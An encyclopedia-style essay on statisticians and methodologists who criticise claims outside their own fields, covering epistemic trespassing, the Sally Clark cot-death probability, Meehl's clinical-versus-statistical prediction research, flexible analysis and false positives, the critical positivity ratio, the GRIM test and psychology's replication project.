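# Statisticians and methodologists correcting claims in fields not their own

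## What is an outside methodologist, and what is epistemic trespassing?

Statisticians and other specialists in research method sometimes correct claims in fields where they have never worked. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) did so when it objected to a calculation from the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering two of her babies. A medical expert witness had squared a published frequency of sudden infant death syndrome (cot death) in families that shared some of her family's characteristics, to get a frequency of 1 in 73 million for two such deaths in one family. The Society pointed out that squaring is valid only if cot deaths within a family are independent, and that nobody had shown they are.

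The critics in this case were methodologists, people whose expertise lies in how researchers gather and analyse evidence, whatever the subject. They include statisticians and specialists in measurement or survey design. An outside methodologist applies that expertise to a field in which they have done no research. Such disputes have arisen over psychological diagnosis, medical trials, COVID-19 antibody surveys and, more recently, surveys and benchmarks in artificial intelligence. Some of the corrections changed a science, and some were confident mistakes. The critic usually deserves a hearing, since the rules for combining probabilities or drawing a sample are the same in paediatrics as in agriculture. But applying those rules always requires assumptions about the subject, which an outsider may get wrong.

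### Fields, experts and trespassers

Philosophers call this risk epistemic trespassing ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes trespassers as thinkers who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes, who maintained that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers' studies found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) extends the term to untrained people who overrule experts. The narrower sense fits methodologists better because they have expertise of their own.

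Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions or topics, which may be far smaller than a university discipline. He defines an expert in a field as someone who has, at a given time, enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert does not need credentials and does not have to be right. Isaac Newton counts as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

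Trespassing is harder to spot when a question belongs to more than one field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized, or hybrid, when answering it requires combining resources from two or more fields. Those resources may be evidence, the skills for interpreting it, or both. To explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, for example, researchers need evidence and techniques from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne adds that a question can be hybrid even when people from only one field are trying to answer it. This is common in medicine, where doctors may take up a question that calls for statistical skill without involving a statistician.

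The cot death calculation makes it clear why a statistical question about medicine is hybrid. For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The rule holds for dice, harvests and infant deaths. By squaring, the witness used P(A), the chance of a first cot death in a family, in place of P(B given A), the chance of a second in a family that has already had one. Whether the two chances are equal depends on facts about babies and households. The Society thought that they almost certainly differ, because unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose some families, but no theorem gives the size of the difference. If, purely for illustration, a first death made a second ten times as likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million. A statistician can notice an assumption that a doctor untrained in probability may miss, but needs knowledge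 of cot death to estimate how much a first death changes the chance of a second.

People can fall short on a hybrid question because they lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. An outside statistician may lack both, because fields have their own interpretive skills, such as reading a post-mortem report or judging whether the patients in a trial really took their pills. Ballantyne concludes that experts who recognise that they are trespassing have reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. But Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, hold that one such defence is available more often than most philosophers have recognised.

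Ballantyne objects to confident opinions. Investigating another field's questions can be proper even for someone who isn't entitled to a firm answer. He also thinks experts can make conditional claims without trespassing, since he treats a claim of the form "if the other field shows that p, then q follows" as part of the speaker's own field. The Society's remark about squaring had this form.

### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

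Under Ballantyne's definition, a person either is an expert or is not. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, drew finer distinctions from their own fieldwork among scientists. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they write that a sociologist arriving in a laboratory starts with no expertise in its science. With effort, the visitor may acquire *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss the work in an interesting way with the people who do it. Visiting sociologists rarely acquire *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the work themselves and add to the science.

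Neither kind of expertise depends on certificates. Collins and Evans take their main example from a study by another sociologist, Brian Wynne, of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident had contaminated their hills. The farmers knew the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and they had farmed beside a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans judge that in some respects the farmers had more contributory expertise than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. In their view, two such bodies of expertise can combine as long as one side has interactional expertise in the other's subject, and only that side can take responsibility for combining them. In medical statistics, this means that only one side needs to learn the other's subject. Either the statistician must learn enough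 medicine to talk with doctors, or a doctor must learn enough statistics to talk with statisticians.

*Referred expertise* is experience in one field applied to another. The name comes from referred pain, as when a back injury causes pain in the leg. Collins and Evans give the example of managers of large scientific projects, who have never worked in most of the specialisms they coordinate but know from research in a related science what it takes to make a contribution. They also think that people have badly overrated this kind of expertise, and that this did harm in the 1950s and 1960s, when scientific training alone often gave a person authority on subjects outside their own.

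*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) returns to the idea and distinguishes a manager's feel for people from technical knowledge. A manager can use that feel in a new field without understanding its technical content, for example to judge when to discount a scientist's strident claims for a favourite approach. Technical knowledge is useful in a new field only if the person who has it also has at least interactional expertise there.

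They also describe a more modest service, which they call a deliverable: someone solves a set of equations or analyses a data set to order. The supplier need not understand the scientific purpose, because experts in the field take responsibility for fitting the result into their work. Much consulting statistics presumably works this way. An outside critic has no such arrangement. Unless someone in the field checks whether the calculation suits the subject, the critic must judge that alone, and interactional expertise matters most for that judgment.

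### From insider to stranger

Being an outsider is therefore a matter of degree. The table sets out a rough scale, with the cot death question as the illustration.

| Position | Acquaintance with the field | Expertise in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising insider | Does research on the question | Contributory | A paediatrician who studies cot death |
| Specialist in the field's methods | Analyses the field's data alongside insiders | Interactional, often contributory | A medical statistician who works on infant mortality |
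| Neighbour | Works on related problems | Referred, sometimes interactional | A statistician who works on adult disease |
| Reader of the literature | Has read the papers but never worked with their authors | General method, plus what is in print | An economist who checks the published tables |
| Complete stranger | Has met a single claim | General method only | A probability theorist who hears the figure on the news |

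The same criticism can come from several of these positions. Nearly two years before the Society's statement, Watkins (2000) examined the mathematics of the Clark conviction in *Conviction by mathematical error?*, published in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Its subtitle urged doctors and lawyers to get probability theory right. A medical degree does not make someone an insider on every medical question. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, which argues against Canada's breast-screening guidelines, cites the fact that kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018 as a sign of trespassing.

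The distance between an expert's own field and the one they comment on matters for two reasons. First, Ballantyne and Dunning argue that an expert's skills are less likely to work in a distant field than in a nearby one, because using a skill well takes some familiarity with the subject. Second, according to the sociologists Collins and Evans, scientists directly involved in a controversy hear the counter-arguments constantly and are slow to make up their minds, whereas scientists a little further out learn of it from digests and become certain sooner. Reading the original papers does not completely solve this problem. *Forensic Anthropology as a Discipline* quotes a later warning from Collins and Evans that a reader who has no contact with the researchers can get a false impression of both what a science contains and how certain it is.

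A group of critics can cover more of the scale than any one of them. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, challenged the mathematics behind a well-known claim in psychology that a precise ratio of positive to negative emotions distinguishes people who flourish. Alan Sokal was a physicist with a post in mathematics, and Harris Friedman belonged to two psychology faculties. According to Bower, in *Ratio for a good life exposed as ‘nonsense’*, Nicholas Brown was a part-time master's student in positive psychology with little mathematical education beyond high school.

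### Some statistical terms

Critics of method use much the same few terms in whatever field they enter. A *false positive* is a result that indicates something that is absent, such as a positive test in a healthy person. The *specificity* of a test is the share of people without the condition who correctly test negative, so a specificity of 99 per cent means one false positive, on average, for every hundred healthy people tested. The *base rate* is how common the condition is in a given population. If 1 per cent of 10,000 people have a condition, a test that catches every case and has a specificity of 99 per cent will give 100 true positives and about 99 false ones, so nearly half of the positive results will be wrong.

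In a *significance test*, a researcher calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when that probability is below 5 per cent. The problem of *multiple comparisons* arises when a researcher tests many hypotheses and some pass by chance. With twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A *confidence interval* is a range of values that expresses the uncertainty of an estimate. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95 per cent interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the assumptions behind the calculation held.

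A *confounder* is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so that the two move together even if neither affects the other. An *out-of-sample test* checks a formula or model against data not used to build it. A flexible enough model can fit the data used to build it but fail to predict any other data.

### Which objections travel

In every case of outside criticism, the question is which objections to method apply across fields and which require knowledge of the subject. For example, anyone can calculate the number of false positives from a specificity and a base rate, but the specificity of a given blood test depends on its chemistry and on whose blood is tested. Any statistician can say that a study should guard against confounders, but naming one that matters takes some knowledge of the subject.

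An objection is *content-neutral* if people can check it without knowing the subject, and *domain-dependent* if it is correct only when some fact about the subject is true. Pointing out a contradiction is one of the most content-neutral kinds of criticism, and Ballantyne allows that it may not involve trespassing.

The statisticians in the Clark case raised both content-neutral and domain-dependent objections. One content-neutral objection was that squaring the probability of a single cot death requires the deaths to be independent. Another, in the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), was that the same data had been used both to choose the characteristics for classifying the family and to estimate the frequency of cot death in families of that class, which can bias the estimate. The letter also stated that the error in the 1 in 73 million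 figure almost certainly worked against the defendant. This claim is domain-dependent because it holds only if cot deaths cluster in families. If parents who had lost one baby took so much more care that a second death became less likely, the error would help the defendant, and only medical evidence can rule that out.

Critics also differ in how much they try to show. An *undercutting* criticism is an objection that the evidence does not support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. A *counter-estimate* is the critic's own answer, meant to replace the one criticized. It usually requires more knowledge of the field, because the critic has to supply facts as well as question them. The Society undercut the figure of 1 in 73 million without offering another number. Its argument could not establish whether Clark had killed her children. According to CSAFE, an American research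 centre for forensic statistics, a court overturned her conviction in 2003 because of additional medical evidence of a possible bacterial infection in one of the babies.

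## What did Meehl show about clinical judgement and formulas?

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two methods of predicting what a person will do. In the clinical method, a professional thinks over the facts of a case, often with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, also called actuarial or mechanical, someone enters the facts into an equation or looks them up in a table. Meehl found that the statistical method did as well or better in nearly every study available to him. He was criticizing his own profession, unlike the statisticians in the Clark case.

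### Gathering data and combining them

Meehl distinguished between the kind of data a psychologist uses and the method of combining them. A psychologist can put a test score into an equation or weigh it informally against everything else known about the patient. An interview impression can also go into an equation if someone records it, for example as a rating from 1 to 5. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, stress this point because some clinicians thought that Meehl was defending tests against interviews. His claim was only about how to combine the data into a forecast.

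A 1941 study of electroshock therapy illustrates the distinction. Phyllis Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to the treatment. Many items were clinical impressions, and some were highly speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, drawing on earlier research. The psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 90 per cent of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists did so for about 52 per cent. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Much of what went into the scale was the sort of inference psychiatrists made every day, so its advantage did not come from better instruments.

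Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, thought that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression equation that used the coded features did predict survival. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a similar example from Meehl's book. Skilled readers of interview records rated several factors in each case, and a crude index of those ratings correlated .52 with the outcome in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly, their forecasts had no validity, and they did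 not agree with one another.

### A formula with equal weights

The usual statistical formula is a *multiple regression*, which gives each cue the weight that best fits a set of past cases. Dawes calls this a *proper* linear model. In an *improper* one, the builder chooses the weights some other way, such as by guessing or by making them all equal.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A clinic wants to know which of its patients are most likely to relapse within a year. It records three cues, and a higher value on each suggests a higher risk:

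- the number of earlier episodes, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1
- a symptom score from a questionnaire, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5
- the clinician's own rating of the patient's isolation, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2

To put the cues on the same scale, a clerk subtracts each cue's average from its value and divides by that cue's standard deviation. The formula is the sum of the three results, which the table gives in brackets.

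| Patient | Earlier episodes | Symptom score | Isolation rating | Formula's total | Clinician's forecast of relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (+2) | 15 (−1) | 5 (0) | +1 | 70% |
| B | 2 (0) | 25 (+1) | 7 (+1) | +2 | 45% |
| C | 4 (+2) | 15 (−1) | 5 (0) | +1 | 40% |

The clinician focused on patient A's four earlier episodes but, a week later, gave more weight to patient C's mild symptoms. A and C have identical cues, so unless something else distinguishes them, the gap between the clinician's estimates of 70 and 40 per cent is noise. The formula applies the same weights every time, so it gives A and C the same total, and it ranks B above them. Only a follow-up of many patients could establish whether that ranking is right.

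Consistency alone can make a formula more accurate than the person whose judgements it was fitted to. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' judgements of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on the patients' answers to a personality questionnaire. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and then tested the equations against those diagnoses. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the corresponding clinicians, while Grove and Meehl report that all of them were.

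Dawes's best-known evidence for equal weights comes from his own department. Staff at Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission, and Dawes tried to predict the ratings from an entrance examination, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. A regression equation's predictions correlated .38 with the ratings when he tested it on students not used to set its weights. The correlation was .48 for equal weights and .19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

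The committee's figure is less certain than the other two. A change in its rating scale left only 23 students for that comparison, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around .19 runs from about −.24 to .56. The comparison also leaves out the applicants the committee rejected, some of whom it may have judged correctly.

Equal weights do well because regression weights estimated from a small sample are unstable. Dawes says regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones. Someone must still choose relevant cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Grove and Meehl also found that simple sums of raw scores tended to do worse than weighted equations, possibly because a raw sum doesn't weight the cues equally. In the invented clinic, the symptom score varies five times as much as the number of episodes, so it would dominate the total.

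### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from prisons in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the man's age, and counted how many were favourable. According to figures from Meehl's book, quoted by Pollock, 76 per cent of the count's predictions of success on parole were correct, compared with 85 and 80 per cent of those made by two prison psychiatrists. For predictions of failure, the figures were 69 per cent for the count and 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. Unlike the count, the psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and make no forecast.

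By 1954 Meehl had between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. Another author later found that the one exception had inflated statistics, so it no longer counted as an exception. Meehl acknowledged that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, that he knew little about the skill of many of the clinicians, and that some researchers had tested their equation on the same people they had used to build it. He declined to endorse a stronger generalization by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin.

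The largest count came from William Grove, a former student of Meehl's. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of forecasts about health and behaviour in a meta-analysis, whose design and main results Grove and Meehl had already described. They looked for studies in English since the 1920s in which people and a mechanical method made forecasts about the same individuals. They excluded any study in which the formula used information the clinicians did not have, which left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. They took the median difference within each study and counted one side as better only if that difference was at least about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies and clinicians in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level.

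Grove and colleagues found that formulas were, on average, about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. Grove and Meehl describe the same research more strongly, calling the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. They count 64 studies favouring formulas and 8 favouring clinicians, or 47 and 6 per cent, which are the figures in those ranges most favourable to formulas. In the analysis most favourable to clinicians, they did substantially better in about one study in six.

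The stronger wording also depends on counting draws in the formula's favour. Grove and Meehl defend this on cost grounds. Meehl had estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. But they concede that a commercial service for interpreting a personality test could cost more than a clinician who interpreted it in under an hour. So a draw favours the formula only where the formula is cheaper, which varies from clinic to clinic.

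In most of the tasks researchers have studied, professionals who combined facts in their heads did no better than a formula, and in a large minority they did clearly worse. Years of experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively badly when they had interview data, although one might expect interviews to give them an advantage. The 8 studies in which clinicians beat the formula had no obvious feature in common, so they do not reveal a kind of prediction that clinicians are better at.

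### Broken legs and other objections

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to relying on formulas. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep to the equation. Clinicians argued that they often know such a fact about a patient, too rare for anyone to have put it into a formula.

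Grove and Meehl reply that the clinician and the formula are right equally often where they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose, in an invented example with only two possible outcomes, that a clinician overrules the formula in 20 cases out of 100. If the clinician is right in 12 of those, the formula is right in the other 8, and the clinician gets 4 more cases right overall. In the studies, clinicians seldom do better than the formula, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they overrule it. But that holds only for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. In a study where the two were about equally accurate, they were also right about equally often when they disagreed.

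The argument also does not show that every kind of overruling fails. Clinicians may disagree with a formula because they have noticed something like a broken leg, or because they weigh the ordinary cues badly. Grove and Meehl admit that good decisions made for the first reason could be hidden among poor ones made for the second, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They suggest that clinicians should overrule a formula only when the evidence is very clear. A broken leg is an unusually good reason because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it affects walking, whereas a therapist's hunch about a patient's marriage has neither advantage. In one study from Meehl's book, college counsellors who knew the formula's forecast of students' grades still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

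Critics also doubted that the comparisons were fair. In most of the 136 studies, however, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Critics also complained that the clinicians had never learned from their mistakes, but when Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, they still fell well short of a simple formula with equal weights. Some comparisons may still have been unfair to the clinicians, since Meehl had conceded that an undescribed physician in an old study might not be a fair sample of clinical skill.

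A formula may also fail when a clinic applies it to patients unlike those it came from. Grove and Meehl answer that clinicians have the same problem, because they too learned from other patients. A clinic can also check a borrowed formula by tallying its correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. But this reply applies only when nobody has a good reason to think the new patients are very different. If the law on probation changes, for example, Grove and Meehl say that someone must test the formula again and update it. Anyone can keep the tally, but judging the objection also takes some knowledge of the subject, because someone has to know which changes are likely to matter.

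Some clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl imagine a physician who recommends an operation but refuses to say how often it kills because the patient is not a mere statistic, an answer nobody would accept. Grove and Meehl do recognize that it is hard to decide which group a person belongs to. The chance that a man of 75 will die within a year goes up if he has a damaged heart valve and down if he walks five miles a day. Each added fact leaves fewer similar men from whom to calculate a rate, and no theorem determines when to stop adding facts.

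Some critics also objected that deciding by formula treats people as objects. Grove and Meehl reply that a practitioner who chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings before the patient's good. Dawes later went further, arguing that relying on intuition is unethical when a properly tested formula is available, according to Lilienfeld and Waller's (2005) summary in *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered*. In both arguments, accuracy is the main thing owed to the person a decision affects. But Burgess's 21 parole factors included the nationality of the prisoner's father, and a prisoner could reasonably object to that however well it predicted.

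### A critic from inside the profession

Meehl was himself a clinical psychologist, though his book can look like a statistician's verdict on psychologists. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (Meehl, 1973), he wrote that he held a specialist diploma in the field, which was of little use to him as an academic, and advertised in the telephone directory. As department chair, he would hire only practitioners to teach clinical courses. He described his approach to therapy as one-third Freud, with the rest divided between the psychologists Albert Ellis and B. F. Skinner. His doctoral work produced one of the scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the questionnaire that Goldberg's clinicians interpreted.

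The case is therefore poor evidence that outsiders can correct a science. Meehl had contributory expertise, which he used, for instance, to estimate the cost of a case conference and to judge which of the clinicians' objections deserved a serious answer. Burgess was closer to an outsider because he was a sociologist testing psychiatrists, although parole was a natural subject for sociology.

Still, the central criticism depended little on knowledge of the field being studied. Anyone who has the forecasts and the outcomes can count which method was right more often, and a clerk could apply most of the formulas. The finding also held far from Meehl's own specialty, in studies of jaundice, business failures and football games. Researchers ran a new comparison in each field, so Meehl did not have to assume that the finding would hold there.

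Meehl's book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians, according to Grove and Meehl, and prompted a rush of new comparisons. Many of the researchers, including Meehl in a 1959 study, hoped to find that clinicians did better. Meehl was an insider, honoured by his profession and president of the American Psychological Association in 1962, but more than thirty years later most practitioners still made predictions by informal judgement. Grove and Meehl, who were on one side of the dispute, put this down mainly to poor scientific training, along with fear of losing jobs and attachment to theories. Robert Holt, a long-standing critic, had suggested instead that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgement.

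By 2005 researchers were arguing less about the question. Grove judged in a review, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), that Meehl's early conclusion had held up extremely well. In the same journal issue, the psychologist Drew Westen accepted the main lesson but defended clinicians as a source of hypotheses and test questions, which belong to the gathering side of Meehl's distinction. Yet Lilienfeld and Waller cite a 2005 survey in which many clinical psychologists with doctorates were unfamiliar with the results of the comparisons.

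## How did psychology receive its methodological critics?

Meehl also criticized the way psychologists test their theories. Most test against a *null hypothesis*, usually that two groups do not differ at all, and count a significant difference as support for the theory that predicted it. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that this is a very weak test and that better research makes it weaker.

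A theory in physics usually predicts a number, so more precise measurement makes a wrong theory more likely to fail. Psychological theories usually predict only a direction, such as that first-born children are more anxious than their siblings. Meehl believed that the exact null hypothesis is almost never true of people, because nearly every trait is slightly related to nearly every other. He cited records of 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, in which 91 per cent of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religion and an interest in woodworking, were statistically significant. With a large enough sample, a psychologist will therefore find a difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

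In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) partly blamed significance testing for the slow progress of clinical, social and personality psychology, where theories "fade away as people lose interest". He also listed 20 difficulties in the subject matter itself. His argument against significance testing depends on the null hypothesis being false nearly everywhere, which is plausible for surveys of traits but less so for an experiment in which the treatment may do nothing.

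Psychologists honoured Meehl but mostly went on testing as before. He first gave the 1978 paper as a lecture when he received an award from clinical psychologists, and he was still making the same argument in Meehl (1990). A few colleagues responded, including Serlin and Lapsley, whose *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985) proposed a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. Even the sympathetic statistician Andrew Gelman admitted in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had never noticed the paper's main argument, although Meehl had put it in italics in the first paragraph.

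### How flexible analysis produces false positives

Meehl's objection applies even when researchers plan one analysis and report it in full, but psychologists often had more freedom than that. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used a computer simulation to measure how much that freedom matters. They drew 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and analysed them as a flexible researcher might. A single planned test would have given a false positive 5 per cent of the time.

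| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Report either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

This is the problem of multiple comparisons, except that readers see only one of the tests. To demonstrate it with real people, Simmons and his co-authors played students either the Beatles' song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they got the impossible result that the Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger. They then disclosed what they had left out, including a third song and several other measures.

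Their remedy was mainly disclosure. Authors would have to decide in advance on a rule for ending data collection, for example, and report every measure and condition. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they had expected trouble getting the paper published, but other researchers soon cited it, sometimes for the wrong reason. A 2012 article cited it to defend a small sample, as though a larger one would have made a false positive more likely. For a single planned test, the false-positive rate does not depend on sample size, but it rises when researchers look at the result before deciding whether to recruit more people.

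Some reformers also read too much into the paper. The 60.7 per cent figure applies to a hypothetical researcher who uses all four freedoms, and does not measure how many researchers do. Yet many articles cited the paper as evidence that false positives are common in psychology, according to *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022). John Ioannidis had argued in 2005 that most published research findings are false, but that claim also depended on assumptions about how researchers behave. Anyone can run the simulation, but choosing which freedoms to include requires some knowledge of how psychologists work, which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had from running such experiments themselves.

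### The critical positivity ratio

The challenge by Brown, Sokal and Friedman to a precise ratio of emotions came from much further outside psychology. In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson, a prominent researcher in positive psychology, and Marcial Losada had claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They claimed that these limits held for individuals, couples and groups of any size.

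The number came from fluid dynamics. In 1963 Edward Lorenz published three equations as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. One constant in them, r, roughly measures how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. Losada had studied 60 business teams of eight people, whose remarks observers coded from behind one-way mirrors. He counted the statistical links between the members' contributions and simply set r equal to the count, which averaged 32 for the most successful teams and 18 for the least. In 2004 he and Emily Heaphy proposed a formula linking this count, c, to the ratio of positive to negative remarks:

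P/N = (c − i − 1) / b

Here i is 16, a starting value in Losada's computer simulation, and b is 8/3, another constant in Lorenz's equations. With the remaining constant, σ, set at 10, the boundary of chaotic behaviour lies at r = 24.7368. Fredrickson and Losada equated chaos with flourishing and put that value in place of c:

(24.7368 − 16 − 1) / (8/3) = 2.9013

Brown and colleagues found no reason to think that the equations describe emotions. Such equations apply only to quantities that change smoothly and without randomness, at a rate determined by their present values alone. Losada had published no measurements of such quantities. His graphs were simulations of Lorenz's equations with psychological labels attached. The formula also used the simulation's starting value to describe long-run behaviour, although in the chaotic case long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting value.

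Even if the equations had applied, the critical ratio would have been arbitrary, because it depended on σ = 10, a value an earlier researcher had chosen for convenience in 1962. With σ = 16 the equations behave in much the same way, but the ratio becomes 4.17.

A mathematician who knew no psychology could check nearly all of this. A few objections concerned how people behave. For instance, the critics thought it implausible that a team's ratio of positive to negative remarks would swing repeatedly between about 10 and 50 in an hour, but anyone with experience of business meetings can judge that.

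Getting psychologists to listen was harder. Andrés Navas had published a similar, shorter critique of Losada's work in a French mathematics publication in 2011, but even Brown and his co-authors learned of it only after their own article appeared. Brown first wrote to Sokal in November 2011, explaining that he was a student without credentials and doubted that anyone would publish him. Sokal (2015) recounts in *Physics envy in psychology* that *American Psychologist*, which had published the original claim, summarily rejected their critique ten days after they submitted it. They appealed, and the journal reversed its decision within three hours.

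The journal also printed a reply, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, in which Fredrickson (2013) wrote that she had neither the expertise nor the insight to defend Losada's mathematics on her own. Losada declined to contribute to the reply, but he told a student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel (2013), that data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3. A formal correction then withdrew the mathematical model and the predictions based on it, but not the whole article. The journal that published Losada and Heaphy's formula later attached an expression of concern to their paper (Retraction Watch, *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*).

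Fredrickson kept the claim that, within bounds, people with higher ratios tend to do better, which her critics had never disputed. She also wanted more research on whether a tipping point exists. Her evidence included two samples of students. In the first, the flourishing group had an average ratio of 3.2 and the others 2.3, on either side of the proposed tipping point of 2.9. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, answered that a straight-line relationship would produce the same pattern, because sorting students into only two groups discards the information needed to detect a jump. They also estimated that about 36 per cent of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. Because the raw data no longer existed, they based this estimate on published averages and assumed a normal distribution. After undercutting the theory behind the tipping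 point in their first article, they had now given evidence against the tipping point itself.

### A check on impossible averages

Brown's next well-known contribution needed only arithmetic. He and James Heathers, who worked on measuring heart rate, noticed that some averages in psychology papers are impossible. They called their check for such averages *granularity-related inconsistency of means*, or GRIM.

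Suppose that 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 28 × 5.19 is 145.32. The nearest possible totals give

145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21

to two decimal places, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 5.19. For a group of this size, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, and the check would catch about 72 per cent of means with random endings. With 100 or more people answering a single question, every ending is possible and the check is useless.

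In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers tried to apply their test to 260 recent articles from leading journals. They could test 71, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 appeared to contain several. They asked for the data behind 21 of these articles and received 9 datasets. Each confirmed at least one error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. The articles whose data they did not receive may contain more errors or fewer.

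The arithmetic is the same whatever the study is about, but the checker has to know how many people answered the question, whether they could give half points, and whether the reported score is an average of several questions. The checker also can't tell from an impossible mean what went wrong. The cause may be a misprint, an unreported missing answer or invented data, and the paper's conclusion may still hold after the correction.

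### Repeating a hundred studies

Researchers cannot determine how many published findings are true from simulations or checks on averages. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) approached the question by repeating 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. Brian Nosek, a social psychologist at the University of Virginia, led the 270 authors. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from about .40 to .20. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology. The replication teams themselves judged that 39 per cent of the findings had replicated overall, the figure The New York Times (2026) later reported.

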